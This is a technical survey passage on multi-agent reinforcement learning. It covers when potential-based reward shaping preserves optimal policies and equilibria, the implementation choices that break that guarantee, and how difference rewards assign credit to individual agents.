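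More data may not get the team out of a poor equilibrium. *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (2025) points out that if the expected gradient leads to a poor equilibrium, the agents will go there even without sampling error. Potential-based shaping does not change the expected gradient when the learner computes it from complete returns, because shaping subtracts the same Φ(s) for every action in a state, and this cancels out of the average. Shaping may reduce noise, but its steering of the agents in the coordination game relied on Q-learning, which updates its estimates from other estimates.

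Another option is to change the learning rule. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2022) uses a stag hunt as an example. Two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag and 2 each if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 3. Against a partner who chooses at random, stag pays 2 on average and hare pays 2.5, so ordinary learners drift towards hare. Pareto Actor-Critic instead values each action as if the partner will respond in the way that is best for the agent, so it values stag at 4 and hare at 3. It reached the best equilibrium in all 21 distinct two-by-two games in which the agents share their most preferred outcome, and in three larger games from Claus and Boutilier. However, it has to search over joint actions, whose number grows exponentially with the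 number of agents.

Claus and Boutilier had already used the same optimistic maximum to guide exploration. This method did poorly when the penalty in their second game was 10, because two joint actions are worth 10 and the agents could not coordinate on one. When they weighted the maximum by the estimated probability that the partner would choose the matching action, the agents reached a joint action worth 10 every time.

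Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, had each agent account for how its policy will affect its partner's later learning. They tested this in a stag hunt, using a 21-by-21 grid of starting policies. Ordinary gradient learning led to cooperation from 27.0% of the starting policies, and the opponent-aware method from 42.6%. But the term this method adds shifts the points at which learning stops, so the agents have to phase it out to be sure of reaching an equilibrium of the original game. Potential-based shaping doesn't need to be phased out, because it never moves the equilibria.

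A single agent can change which equilibrium the team reaches. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) trained pairs of language-model agents on a repeated stag hunt, and 90% of the runs ended with both agents hunting hare, at an average reward of 1.30. When one agent learned to influence the other's learning, the runs consistently ended with both hunting stag, at an average reward of about 3.96. This method is called opponent shaping but, despite the name, does not add a potential-based reward.

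### What shaping provably does for learning speed

The preservation theorems do not cover learning speed, and *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can make learning arbitrarily slow. Proofs that shaping helps came much later, and they require the potential, or a similar guess at the states' values, to meet certain conditions.

Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, start from an algorithm that adds a bonus for visiting rarely seen states. They assume a rough estimate of each state's best achievable return, which may be too low by at most a known factor. The algorithm uses this estimate to scale the exploration bonuses and cap its value estimates, so it can rule out parts of the task without exploring them fully. For instance, if the agent starts in the middle of a maze, the algorithm can skip the half without the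 goal. Gupta and colleagues prove a bound on regret, the total return lost while learning, that depends mainly on the remaining states. Their method does not use potential-based rewards, and Halconruy (2025), in *Learning Upper Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL*, observes that it needs a sufficiently accurate estimate from the start.

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, prove a regret bound for potential-based shaping. The potential of each state must be at least the best achievable return from that state and at most H, the number of steps in an episode. For state-action pairs that such a potential shows to be clearly poor, the bound grows with H⁵ instead of H⁶. The algorithm also uses the potential to set its exploration bonuses and cap its estimates, so the theorem does not show that the shaping reward alone causes the improvement.

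Finding a potential that meets this condition is difficult. Li and colleagues describe a walking robot whose best achievable return is 5.5 when it is stable and 5.0 when it is not. Values estimated from recordings of an incompetent demonstrator are −42 for the stable state and −23 for the unstable one, so a potential based on them would penalise the robot for becoming stable. Their method uses recorded data to derive upper bounds of 9.5 and 9.0, which correctly rank the stable state higher. In grid worlds with wind and lava, potentials based on such bounds sped up learning, while those estimated naively from recordings usually slowed it down.

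Both theorems concern one agent in a fixed environment, where each state has a single best achievable return. In a team, the best achievable return also depends on the partner. In the coordination game, the risky state is worth 10 to an agent whose partner reliably plays *a*, and 0 to an agent whose partner chooses at random. The value that the potential is supposed to approximate therefore keeps changing while the partner learns.

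## Conditions under which the shaping guarantee fails

The preservation theorem holds because each potential added to the agent's reward at one step is subtracted at the next, so only the starting potential remains in the total. The guarantee fails when an implementation leaves another term in the total that depends on the agent's actions, as several common programming choices do.

### The last state of an episode

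The first such term is γⁿΦ(sₙ), which remains after n steps unless the episode ends in a state with potential 0. The agent's actions affect both the final state sₙ and the episode length n.

In the coordination game, suppose the potentials are 5 for the start state, 10 for the risky state, 30 for the state that follows a mismatch, and 0 elsewhere. If the program ends the episode when the agents reach the state that follows a mismatch, they never receive the −30 that would cancel its potential. Mismatching then brings shaping rewards of 5 and 20, so it is worth −10 + 25 = 15, while matching is worth 10 − 5 = 5 and the safe route 9 − 5 = 4. Mismatching is then the best joint behaviour, even though every shaping reward has the potential-based form.

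Giving all final states the same potential is not enough to preserve the guarantee when episodes differ in length. With γ = 0.9 and a final potential of 10 everywhere, the leftover term is 5.9 after 5 steps and 1.2 after 20. The agent therefore gets a bonus for ending the episode early, whether or not that helps with the task, while a negative final potential would reward delay.

The standard repair is to set the potential to 0 at the last step, whichever state the agent is in and whenever the episode ends. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) credits this repair to Marek Grześ (2017). *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, 2014) implements it by adding an absorbing state with potential 0. At the end of each episode, every agent moves there regardless of its action and receives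 0 − Φ(sₙ). In the coordination game, this subtracts the 30, so mismatching yields −15.

Setting the potential to 0 at final states is easy to forget when a neural network supplies the potential. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that training does not guarantee that the network will output 0 there, so the designer has to impose it.

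### Two different discount factors

The shaping formula contains a discount factor, and so does the learner. Call the one in the shaping reward γ_F and the learner's γ. If the final potential is 0, the discounted sum is

−Φ(s₀) + (γ_F − γ) [Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

The bracketed term is zero only when the two discount factors are equal. If γ_F is larger, the agent receives extra reward for every step it spends in a state with high potential.

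Suppose γ is 0.95 and an agent moves from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 10, then stays there forever. If the shaping term uses the same discount factor (γ_F = 0.95), the agent receives a shaping reward of 9.5 on arrival and −0.5 at every later step, for a discounted total of 0. If γ_F = 1, it receives 10 on arrival and nothing afterwards, for a total of 10. The agent can then get a higher return by staying in a high-potential state than by finishing the task.

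In most of their *SAT-MARL* experiments, Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020) used a discount factor of 1.0 for shaping and 0.95 for learning. Up to eight agents carried items between machines in a simulated factory. They acknowledge that the guarantee requires equal factors but call the practical impact of using unequal ones "negligible (at least in our case)". They base this on a fourth experiment, in which both factors were 1.0 and each episode ended in an absorbing state with potential 0. That experiment also introduced emergency signals and used only one of the three learning algorithms, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the discount factor.

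Their design also has no separate task reward. Instead, the potential itself rises by 1 for each finished task and falls with each step, collision or other violation. When the cancellation works perfectly, such a design gives every policy the same return. In the first three experiments, the agents kept their reward for finished tasks because it was not subtracted at the end of the episode. In the fourth, as Ritz and colleagues describe it, the theorem holds, but there is no task reward whose optimal policies it could preserve. The agents in that experiment still learned to obey the emergency signals, which differences in total return cannot explain. The factory results are therefore weak evidence of how much a mismatch matters when shaping is added to a separate task reward.

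The 2026 paper *When LLM Reward Design Fails* does not claim invariance for its generated rewards, partly because they omit the discount correction.

### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to revise the potential as the agents learn, for instance because the best achievable return from a state depends on how well the partner plays. Suppose γ is 1 and an agent enters a state while its potential is 5. Before the agent leaves, an update lowers the potential to 2. If the program uses the new value, the agent gains 5 on entering and loses only 2 on leaving, so it keeps a shaping reward of 3 that the theorem does not account for.

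Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, prove that changing potentials are safe under one rule: the program must fix a state's potential when the agent enters the state and use the same number when the agent leaves. Write t and t′ for the times at which the agent arrives in s and s′. The shaping reward is then

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

The intermediate terms then cancel as before, leaving −Φ(s₀, t₀). A single agent's optimal policies and a team's Nash equilibria stay the same. The end-of-episode condition still applies.

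The potential does not have to converge for the agent to learn. Earlier work had assumed that an agent could not converge before its shaping reward did, so Devlin and Kudenko tested potentials that never converge. They put one agent in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps and drew a new random potential between 0 and 50 each time the agent entered a state. In a second version, they drew the potential between 0 and the distance to the goal, which tended to encourage the agent to move away from the goal. Over 100 repeats, the agents learned the 41-step route in both versions, though more slowly than without shaping.

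They also gave random potentials to both agents in a version of the coordination game where the safe route pays 5. In one setup, the mismatch state always had a potential between 35 and 50, and every other state had at most 15. The agents still never settled on mismatching. They even learned to collect the 10 more often than unshaped agents, which did so less than 10% of the time. Random potentials contain no knowledge about the game, so the improvement must come from how they disturbed exploration. A better final result therefore does not show that a potential was informative.

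Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and initializing the value estimates with the potentials no longer holds if the potentials change during training. Suppose the potential of the next state rises from 5 to 15 after training begins, with γ = 0.9. A shaped learner's error for the action it just took is then 0.9 × 10 = 9 larger than that of a learner that only started with the old potentials in its table. At a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate for that action rises by an extra 0.9 while its estimates for the other actions stay the same, so the two learners can now prefer different actions. A single agent eventually recovers under the usual convergence conditions. In a team, the altered exploration can lead to a different equilibrium, so when the potentials change may matter as well as how they change.

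Modern learners add a complication, because many of them store past steps in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. Bahrpeyma separates the ways of handling the stored shaping rewards:

- If the program keeps both potentials as they were when the step happened, the cancellation holds along the original episode. But each training batch mixes steps from different periods, so the network is learning from rewards that disagree with each other.
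- If it recalculates both potentials with the current function, the rewards in the buffer are consistent and have the ordinary fixed-potential form. They change again at the next update, and the learner faces a sequence of slightly different problems.
- If it recalculates only the potential of the state the agent entered, the terms no longer cancel and neither theorem applies.

A 2026 method by Müller and Kudenko learns a potential from the preferences of a vision-language model, retrains it periodically and recalculates the stored rewards. They cite the theorem for changing potentials, but Bahrpeyma could not tell from their description which terms the program recalculates, and so leaves the claimed guarantee unverified.

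### Clipped rewards

To keep training stable, programmers often clip rewards, which means replacing any value beyond a limit with the limit itself. Suppose an agent loops through three states with potentials 0, 5 and 10, in that order, and γ is 1. The shaping rewards for one lap are +5, +5 and −10, which sum to 0. Clipping at ±8 leaves both gains unchanged but reduces the loss to −8, so the agent gains 2 on each lap and can accumulate reward by repeating the loop.

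Clipping the shaping reward breaks the guarantee because an agent can raise its potential in small steps, which are rewarded in full, and then lose it in one large step, for which the penalty is clipped. The agent can therefore collect net reward by repeating the loop. The extreme case is to drop negative shaping rewards altogether, which caused Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle to ride in circles.

The simplest fix is to limit the potential instead of the reward. If the program caps the potential at 8, the lap passes through 0, 5, 8 and 0, and the rewards are +5, +3 and −8. Multiplying every potential by 0.8 also works, giving rewards of +4, +4 and −8. Either way, each reward is still a difference of potentials, and none exceeds the limit.

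The problem occurs in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which bases its potential on which of a task's conditions the agents have met, where some conditions depend on others. It clips the resulting rewards to between −0.3 and 0.3 to keep them on a similar scale to the final reward. When an agent breaks a basic condition, clipping reduces the large penalty to −0.3, but the agent still recovers the full unclipped amount through smaller rewards as it repairs and rechecks everything. In a chain of three conditions, one such cycle yields a net gain of 0.3 with no improvement in the task. The paper therefore does not claim invariance for the clipped reward.

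Clipping affected only 0.4–5.2% of turns in the recorded data, which covered online shopping, household tasks and mathematics. This is weak reassurance, because a loop that earns reward can become more frequent once an agent finds it.

### Potentials that depend on actions

Designers often know what an agent should do rather than which states are good. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore let the potential depend on the action as well as the state. In the version that looks ahead to the next action a′, the shaping reward is

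F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

When the potential Φ depends on the action as well as the state, the sum of the discounted shaping rewards still telescopes, but it leaves −Φ(s₀, a₀), and the agent chooses a₀. The same holds in every later state, so the learned values equal the true values minus Φ(s, a), which differs between actions.

Suppose two actions are truly worth 10 and 9, and the designer recommends the better one by giving it a potential of 3 and the other a potential of 0. The agent then learns values of 7 and 9, so it chooses the worse action if it picks the highest learned value. Adding each action's potential back when choosing restores the values to 10 and 9, so the agent chooses the better action. With this rule the advice works as intended from the start, because the agent begins with a preference of 3 for the recommended action.

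Action potentials, unlike state potentials, can favor one action over another within the same state. In the climbing game, which has only one state, the designer could give a0 and b0 potentials of 12. Each agent would then begin by choosing the action that leads to the reward of 11. Whether the pair kept choosing these actions would still depend on how much they explored, since a single deviation can bring a penalty of 30.

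Potential-based rewards are awkward for giving advice, though. An expert who wants to give a reward of 1 for a certain action might set its potential to 1 and all others to 0. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) note that without discounting the agent then receives 0 − 1 = −1 for following the advice. They wanted experts to be able to specify any reward, R†, and have a program turn it into potentials.

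Their method learns Φ as a second set of action values, using −R† as the reward. Once learning has settled, Φ satisfies on average

Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

which rearranges to γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a). The left side is the shaping reward, so the agent receives the expert's reward on average. Because Φ changes during training, Harutyunyan and colleagues applied the result for changing potentials and concluded that the learned values differ from the true ones only by the initial potential, Φ₀(s, a). If Φ starts at 0, there would be nothing to add back.

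In a 20-by-20 grid with the goal at the bottom right, an agent that directly received extra reward for moving right or down found a cycle of moves that kept earning it, and reached the goal less and less often. With the converted reward, the agent learned faster than one given no extra reward. The conversion method also beat several alternatives at balancing a pole on a moving cart.

The two claims conflict, however. If the shaping reward equals R† on average, adding it should have the same effect as adding R†, which can change the best policy. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the error. The difference between the learned and true values at time t is the current potential, Φₜ(s, a), not the initial one. The original derivation holds only for the first state and action of the sequence.

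They demonstrated the failure in a 2-by-2 grid with γ = 0.3, where the goal gives a reward of 1 and a bad adviser gives 1 for moving away from it. An agent next to the goal can enter it and collect 1. If it instead keeps stepping away and returning, the advice adds up to 1 + 0.3² + 0.3⁴ + …, or about 1.10. The agents trained with the converted reward did not learn the shortest route, and more exploration did not help. Harutyunyan and colleagues had tested only helpful advice, so their results could not have revealed this failure.

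Adding the current potential back restores the guarantee, and agents with this correction found the shortest route despite the bad adviser. But good advice now made them slower than agents with no advice. When the adviser rewards an action, the action's potential becomes more and more negative. The correction adds back the latest, most negative value, but the agent has already learned from shaping rewards that used earlier, less negative values, so the correction takes away more than the advice gave.

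In Behboudian and colleagues' own solution, policy-invariant explicit shaping, the agent learns its values Q from the task reward only and chooses the action with the highest Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a). The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0, after which the advice has no influence. This worked with both good and bad advice in the small grid, and good advice sped up learning in the larger grid and the cart task. However, they chose the rate of decline to suit the advice, using a setting of 5 for the bad adviser and 50 for the good one. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is cannot tune it this way. In a team, the agents are back in the original game once ξ reaches 0, but the advice may already have determined which equilibrium they are heading for.

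### Exploration bonuses

Many learners receive an intrinsic reward to encourage exploration, usually a bonus for reaching states that are new or hard to predict. These bonuses can distract an agent from its task. Forbes and colleagues cite an agent that became "addicted" to a screen showing random images because it could never predict the next one. The bonuses depend on the agent's whole training history, so a potential defined over states can't express them.

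Forbes and colleagues make a bonus safe by subtracting all of it from the agent's reward at the end of the episode. Their more general method, generalized reward matching, can subtract it earlier, for example a fixed number of steps after each bonus. The method must subtract every bonus exactly once, adjusted for discounting, and no bonus can depend on actions the agent takes later. In two small grid tasks, the method stopped agents from settling on poor policies and sometimes sped up training. Forbes and colleagues prove the result for single agents. The same reasoning should apply to teams, since an agent whose bonuses and subtractions cancel in every episode has the same return as it would without them, whatever its teammates do.

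Bonuses are harder to cancel in long episodes. A penalty that comes k steps after a bonus must be 1/γᵏ times as large to cancel it. With γ = 0.99 and a delay of 1,000 steps, a bonus of 1 requires a penalty of about 23,000. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested both methods that cancel bonuses with later penalties, along with Behboudian and colleagues' fading advice, on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which an agent rarely scores without an exploration bonus. None of the three did better than the plain bonus, which has no guarantee.

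ADOPS, an alternative to potential-based shaping, changes a bonus only where it would change the agent's choice. It estimates task reward and bonus separately for each action. If the bonus would make an inferior action look at least as good as the best one, ADOPS reduces it just enough to prevent this. If the bonus would make one of the best actions look worse than it should, ADOPS raises it. The agent can therefore keep bonuses that depend on its actions, which no potential-based method allows. In Montezuma's Revenge, ADOPS outperformed the unmodified bonus.

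ADOPS can go beyond potential-based shaping because it uses knowledge of the particular task, but this reliance is also a weakness. The proof assumes exact values, while the working version uses the agent's own estimates, which can be badly wrong early in training. In a team, an action's value also depends on the partners' policies, so a correction that is right for their current behaviour may be wrong once that behaviour changes.

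A weaker guarantee covers bonuses that run out. Bahrpeyma describes a 2025 result by Lidayan and colleagues for potentials that depend on everything the agent has experienced, only rise during training and never exceed some limit. In a finite task, the number of different states visited so far is one such potential. It may mislead the agent for a while, but the total reward it can add is limited. For any margin, however small, the agent's task return eventually stays within that margin of the best.

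### When agents see only part of the state

Agents in a team often act on partial observations, such as a camera image or the positions of nearby teammates. The shaping terms still cancel when the potential depends on these observations instead of the true state. If an agent receives γΦ(o′) − Φ(o) for moving from observation o to o′, and the potential is 0 at the end of the episode, the discounted sum is −Φ(o₀). The agent makes its first observation before it acts, so shaping changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount. The best policies among those that use only observations therefore remain the best, and equilibria among them remain equilibria.

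The rule for changing potentials also matters when potentials are computed from sensor readings. Suppose γ is 1 and a robot's reading gives a potential of 5 when it arrives in a state. If the program takes a new reading before the robot leaves and gets 3, the robot keeps a net shaping reward of 2. Random errors would average out, but a robot that can affect its readings, perhaps by turning its camera away, could learn to do so for the reward. Storing the potential computed on arrival and reusing it when the robot leaves prevents this.

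Teammates can also change an agent's potential. Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues use a potential that depends on the other agents' states, so an agent's potential can change even while it stands still. They treat this as a changing potential and rely on the 2012 theorem.

Partial observation reduces the quality of the guidance that shaping provides. Two corridors that look identical to the agent must have the same potential, even if only one leads to the goal. A designer who trains in simulation can compute the potential from the true state instead, and the shaping terms still cancel. But the agent then receives different shaping rewards for steps that look the same to it, which adds noise to its learning.

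The potential can also depend on the agent's belief, a probability for each possible state given what it has observed so far. Adam Eck and colleagues (2016) used the form γΦ(b′) − Φ(b), where b and b′ are the beliefs before and after a step. For instance, a search robot's potential could rise as it becomes more certain where a missing person is, which would reward it for looking around.

Eck and colleagues used potential-based shaping for planners that look only a fixed number of steps ahead. Over h steps, the shaping rewards add up to γʰΦ(b_h) − Φ(b₀), and the planner's actions can influence the first term. That term is the reason for shaping here because it gives the planner an estimate of the rewards beyond its horizon, although it would be a fault in an ordinary episode. The planner may therefore choose differently from an unshaped one, and whether it chooses better depends on how good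 the potential is.

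## Difference rewards: paying each agent for its own contribution

Potential-based shaping helps agents recognise promising states, but each agent's reward still mixes its own successes with those of its teammates. Difference rewards address this structural credit problem. Agent i receives

Dᵢ(z) = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ, cᵢ)

where z is the team's joint action, z₋ᵢ stands for the actions of everyone except agent i, and cᵢ is a default that replaces agent i's own action. The subtracted part is the counterfactual term. If the team scores 10 and would have scored 7 without the agent, the agent receives 3.

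The idea comes from David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer at NASA's Ames Research Center. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), they asked which rewards to give a large number of learning agents so that the whole system scores well. They had in mind systems too complex to model in detail, such as satellite constellations and communication networks, so they assumed little more than that each agent is fairly good at increasing its own reward.

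Wolpert and Tumer's *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* describes two versions, which differ in the default. The *wonderful life utility* uses a fixed default. It is named after Frank Capra's film, whose hero sees what his town would be like if he had never lived. The most natural default is to remove the agent, but any action will do, even one the agent could not take, such as being in several places at once.

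The *aristocrat utility* instead subtracts the average score over the agent's own possible actions, weighted by how likely the agent is to take each one. Suppose the agent's two actions would score 12 and 8 given what its teammates are doing, and it chooses each half the time. The average is 10, so the actions earn 2 and −2. Training changes the probabilities, and with them the average. Once the agent chooses the better action 90% of the time, the average is 11.6 and the rewards are 0.4 and −3.6. The reward therefore depends on behaviour that it also alters. Wolpert and Tumer call this a self-consistency problem, and using a fixed default avoids it.

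### Why the equilibria match those of the shared reward

Suppose the agents act only once. Hold the teammates' actions fixed and let agent i switch from action a to action a′. The counterfactual term depends only on z₋ᵢ and cᵢ, so it is the same before and after the switch and cancels:

Dᵢ(a′, z₋ᵢ) − Dᵢ(a, z₋ᵢ) = G(a′, z₋ᵢ) − G(a, z₋ᵢ)

When an agent changes its action, its reward changes by exactly as much as G. This makes the game a potential game with G as its potential function, so its equilibria are the same as if every agent received G. Because the equation holds for each combination of teammates' actions, it also holds on average when the teammates randomise. The proof works for any fixed default, and for the aristocrat utility as long as the probabilities in the average stay fixed while the agent compares its actions.

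Difference rewards preserve both the ranking of an agent's actions and the gaps in reward between them, which is more than the definition of a factored reward requires. Wolpert and Tumer call a reward factored if, at every joint action, the share of agent i's alternatives that would have done no better is the same under the agent's own reward as under G. A reward could meet this definition by ranking the agent's actions correctly while distorting the gaps between them, and distorted gaps can change the agent's best choice when teammates randomise.

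They also preserve poor equilibria. In the climbing game, take the third action, a2, as the first agent's default. The counterfactual term is then 0, 6 or 5, depending on the partner's action, and the first agent's difference rewards are:

| | b0 | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a0** | 11 | −36 | −5 |
| **a1** | −30 | 1 | −5 |
| **a2** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the partner plays b1, the first agent still does best with a1, so the pair worth 7 remains an equilibrium. Against a partner who chooses at random, a2 still beats a0 by 10 points on average, so the difference reward steers the agent away from the outcome worth 11 early in learning as strongly as the shared reward did. To counter this, a designer needs an addition such as the potential that a method called DRiP adds to the difference reward.

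### How the subtraction removes noise

Paying every agent G is already fully aligned, so the main reason to use difference rewards is learnability, or how strongly an agent's reward depends on its own actions compared with the actions of others. Tumer, Agogino and Wolpert, in *Learning Sequences of Actions in Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, define it as a ratio:

learnability = ‖∂gᵢ/∂zᵢ‖ / ‖∂gᵢ/∂z₋ᵢ‖

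Here gᵢ is agent i's reward. The numerator measures how much the reward changes with the agent's own action, and the denominator how much it changes with everyone else's. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, use a statistical version for agents that choose between discrete actions. It is roughly the difference in expected reward between two of the agent's actions, divided by the standard deviation that comes from the other agents.

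Suppose each of 101 agents adds either 0 or 1 to the team's score G, and all but one choose at random. That agent's choice changes G by 1, while the choices of its 100 teammates give G a standard deviation of 5, so the learnability of G is 0.2. If the default is to add 0, the difference reward is the agent's own 0 or 1, with no noise from its teammates.

Subtracting the counterfactual term leaves the agent's own effect on its reward unchanged, so the numerator of the learnability ratio stays the same. The subtraction raises learnability only if the counterfactual term rises and falls with the teammates' effect on G. A badly chosen default can add noise. Tumer and Wolpert show that, under mild approximations, the aristocrat utility has the highest learnability of all difference rewards.

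Congestion problems show both alignment and noise reduction at work. In a version of Brian Arthur's El Farol bar problem, each agent chooses a night to visit a bar, and a night with x visitors adds

L(x) = x·exp(−x/7)

to the task reward. The score peaks at about 2.58 with seven visitors and falls as the bar gets more crowded. Suppose seven agents have chosen Friday and three have chosen Saturday, and one more has to decide. If its local reward is the score of the night it attends, it gets 2.55 as the eighth arrival on Friday and 2.26 as the fourth on Saturday. It therefore joins the crowd.

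If the default is staying at home, the agent's difference reward is L(8) − L(7), or about −0.02, on Friday and L(4) − L(3), or about 0.30, on Saturday. The agent now goes on Saturday, which is also better for the team. The scores for all other nights cancel, so an agent only needs to know how many others came on the night it chose.

Wolpert and Tumer tested three defaults in a bar problem with seven nights. Agents whose default was an average attendance, spread evenly over the week, quickly reached the best possible score. A default of staying at home gave quite good results and needed less information, since the average default requires the attendance on all seven nights. A default of attending every night did poorly when agents went on only a few nights, but caught up when they went on six. Agents given the shared reward did adequately in small teams and worse as the team grew.

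Tumer and Wolpert found a similar pattern in a problem about combining faulty measuring devices. Each device has a fixed error, and one agent per device decides whether to include it. The goal is to choose devices whose errors average out to nearly zero. In 1,000 runs with 100 agents, agents with the aristocrat utility did best and agents with the shared reward struggled to learn. A simple search that kept any improvement performed between the two. With 1,000 agents, the remaining error was up to 20 times smaller under the aristocrat utility than under the search. In all of these experiments, the agents repeat a single choice, which is the case the proof covers.

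### When an agent can change its own counterfactual

In a task with several steps, a designer can compute a difference reward at each step from the state that the team has reached:

Dᵢ = R(s, a) − R(s, (a₋ᵢ, cᵢ))

R is the task reward for that step. Agent i's current action cannot affect the subtracted term, but its earlier actions helped produce the state s. The agent can therefore increase its total reward over an episode by making the team depend on it.

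Suppose either of two agents can collect a prize worth 10 to the team in the second step. In the first step, one agent can block its teammate's path, which reduces the team's reward by 1. If the agent leaves the path free, its difference reward is 0, because the team would score 10 with or without it. If it blocks the path and then collects the prize, it receives −1 in the first step and 10 in the second, because the blocked teammate could not have collected the prize from that state. Blocking therefore raises the agent's total from 0 to 9 but lowers G from 10 to 9.

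The opposite error is also possible. Suppose one agent opens a door, which lowers the team's reward by 1, and its teammate then goes through and collects 10. Once the door is open, the teammate collects the 10 whatever the first agent does, so the first agent's difference reward for the second step is 0. Its total is −1, even though opening the door raises G from 0 to 9. Malenfant and Richards, in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, study a related credit problem, in which agents benefit from help they never observe.

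Tumer and colleagues avoid these errors by removing the agent from the whole episode. The counterfactual term is then the score the team would have reached if the agent had been absent from the start. Write V(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) for the team's expected return and V(cᵢ, π₋ᵢ) for its return without agent i. The agent's return is

V(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − V(cᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

Nothing that agent i does can influence the second term, so the one-shot proof applies again, with whole policies in place of single actions. The two examples then come out as follows:

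| Agent's behaviour | Task reward | D from the current state | D over the whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the path free | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Blocks the teammate | 9 | 9 | −1 |
| Leaves the door closed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opens the door | 9 | −1 | 9 |

Tumer and colleagues illustrate their method with two agents that have two steps to collect tokens worth 5 and 10. The second agent can reach the 10 in the first step, and the first agent would reach it in the second. If the second agent takes the 10, its difference reward is 10 in the first step and −10 in the second, because the first agent would otherwise have collected the token then. The total is 0, whereas going for the 5 earns the second agent 5 and brings the team's score to 15. If the counterfactual started from the current state, it would not include the −10, since the token is already gone. The second agent would then prefer the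 10, and the team would score 10 instead of 15.

The replay has to let the teammates react to the agent's absence. If it repeats their recorded actions, a teammate that stood still because its path was blocked will also stand still in the replay, and the agent can again gain reward by blocking. Tumer and colleagues could keep the recorded paths because each agent in their grid world chose its moves based only on its own position.

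For a team of n agents, the whole-episode method needs up to n extra simulated episodes for every real one, and a simulator that can run with any one agent removed. An exact aristocrat utility would take far more computation, because it averages over whole sequences of actions. With four actions and ten steps, each agent has about a million possible sequences. Tumer and colleagues therefore averaged only over the latest move, and this approximation did no better than removing the agent.

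The method also makes temporal credit harder. In the token example, the agent receives the −10 in the second step whatever it does then, so the learner has to trace it back to the first step. Even so, with 10 agents on a 10-by-10 grid, agents trained with either kind of difference reward collected tokens nearly optimally. Agents that received the shared reward learned slowly, and agents rewarded only for their own tokens did worse than random movement because they all pursued the most valuable tokens. With 100 agents on a larger grid, those that received the shared reward fell further behind.

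### Estimating the counterfactual

Outside a simulator, the designer often doesn't know what the team would have scored without a given agent. Colby, Duchow-Pressley and colleagues (2016), in *Local Approximation of Difference Evaluation Functions*, let each agent estimate that score from what it can observe. Each agent receives the value of G after every step and learns to predict it from its own state and action. It then subtracts its prediction for a fixed default state and action from the actual value of G.

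In a bar problem with 1,000 agents and ten nights, this estimate eventually worked almost as well as the exact difference reward, though agents took longer to learn. Compared with G, both raised the score nearly tenfold. Colby and colleagues also simulated rovers that had to observe points of interest on a plane. With 10 rovers, the estimate achieved 88% of the performance of the exact difference reward and 23% more than G. With 100 rovers, the figures were 79% and 49%.

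The estimate cannot filter out noise the way an exact counterfactual does, because the default state and action are fixed and an agent therefore subtracts nearly the same number whatever its teammates are doing. Some of the gain over G may instead come from shifting the rewards towards zero, which can change how a learner explores.

Colby and colleagues say that estimation also loses the guarantee of alignment. To see how often this matters, they generated a million random states, moved one rover at random in each, and checked whether the change in G had the same sign as the learned estimate. The signs matched in 94% of states with 10 rovers and 78% with 100. This test measures how well G is predicted, so it is only indirect evidence about the reward the agents received.

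Policy-gradient learners can use a counterfactual without changing what they learn on average. Such a learner raises or lowers the probability of an action according to a score. Like a state's potential, a baseline b that does not depend on the action cancels out of the expected update:

Σₐ π(a) ∇log π(a) b = b ∇Σₐ π(a) = b ∇1 = 0

COMA (Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, uses this fact. Its critic learns Q(s, a), the expected return from a joint action, and the score for agent i is

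Q(s, a) − Σ_b πᵢ(b) Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, b))

This is the aristocrat utility with returns in place of immediate rewards. Because Q includes later rewards, COMA avoids both multi-step errors if its critic is accurate. In the door example, opening the door has a Q-value of 9 and leaving it closed has 0. If an agent does each half the time, its score is 4.5 for opening the door and −4.5 for leaving it closed.

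The critic is hard to train, however, because its targets change as its own estimates and the policies change. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) therefore takes the difference of the reward function instead. Its method, Dr.Reinforce, computes an aristocrat utility for each step and sums these over the rest of the episode. If the reward function is unknown, a variant, Dr.ReinforceR, trains a network to predict the immediate reward, which is an ordinary regression problem with fixed targets.

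*Difference rewards policy gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2022), the journal version of this work, presents a proof that the subtracted sum is a valid baseline. The proof fails for tasks with several steps because it treats the later counterfactual terms as independent of the current action, although that action affects which states the team reaches.

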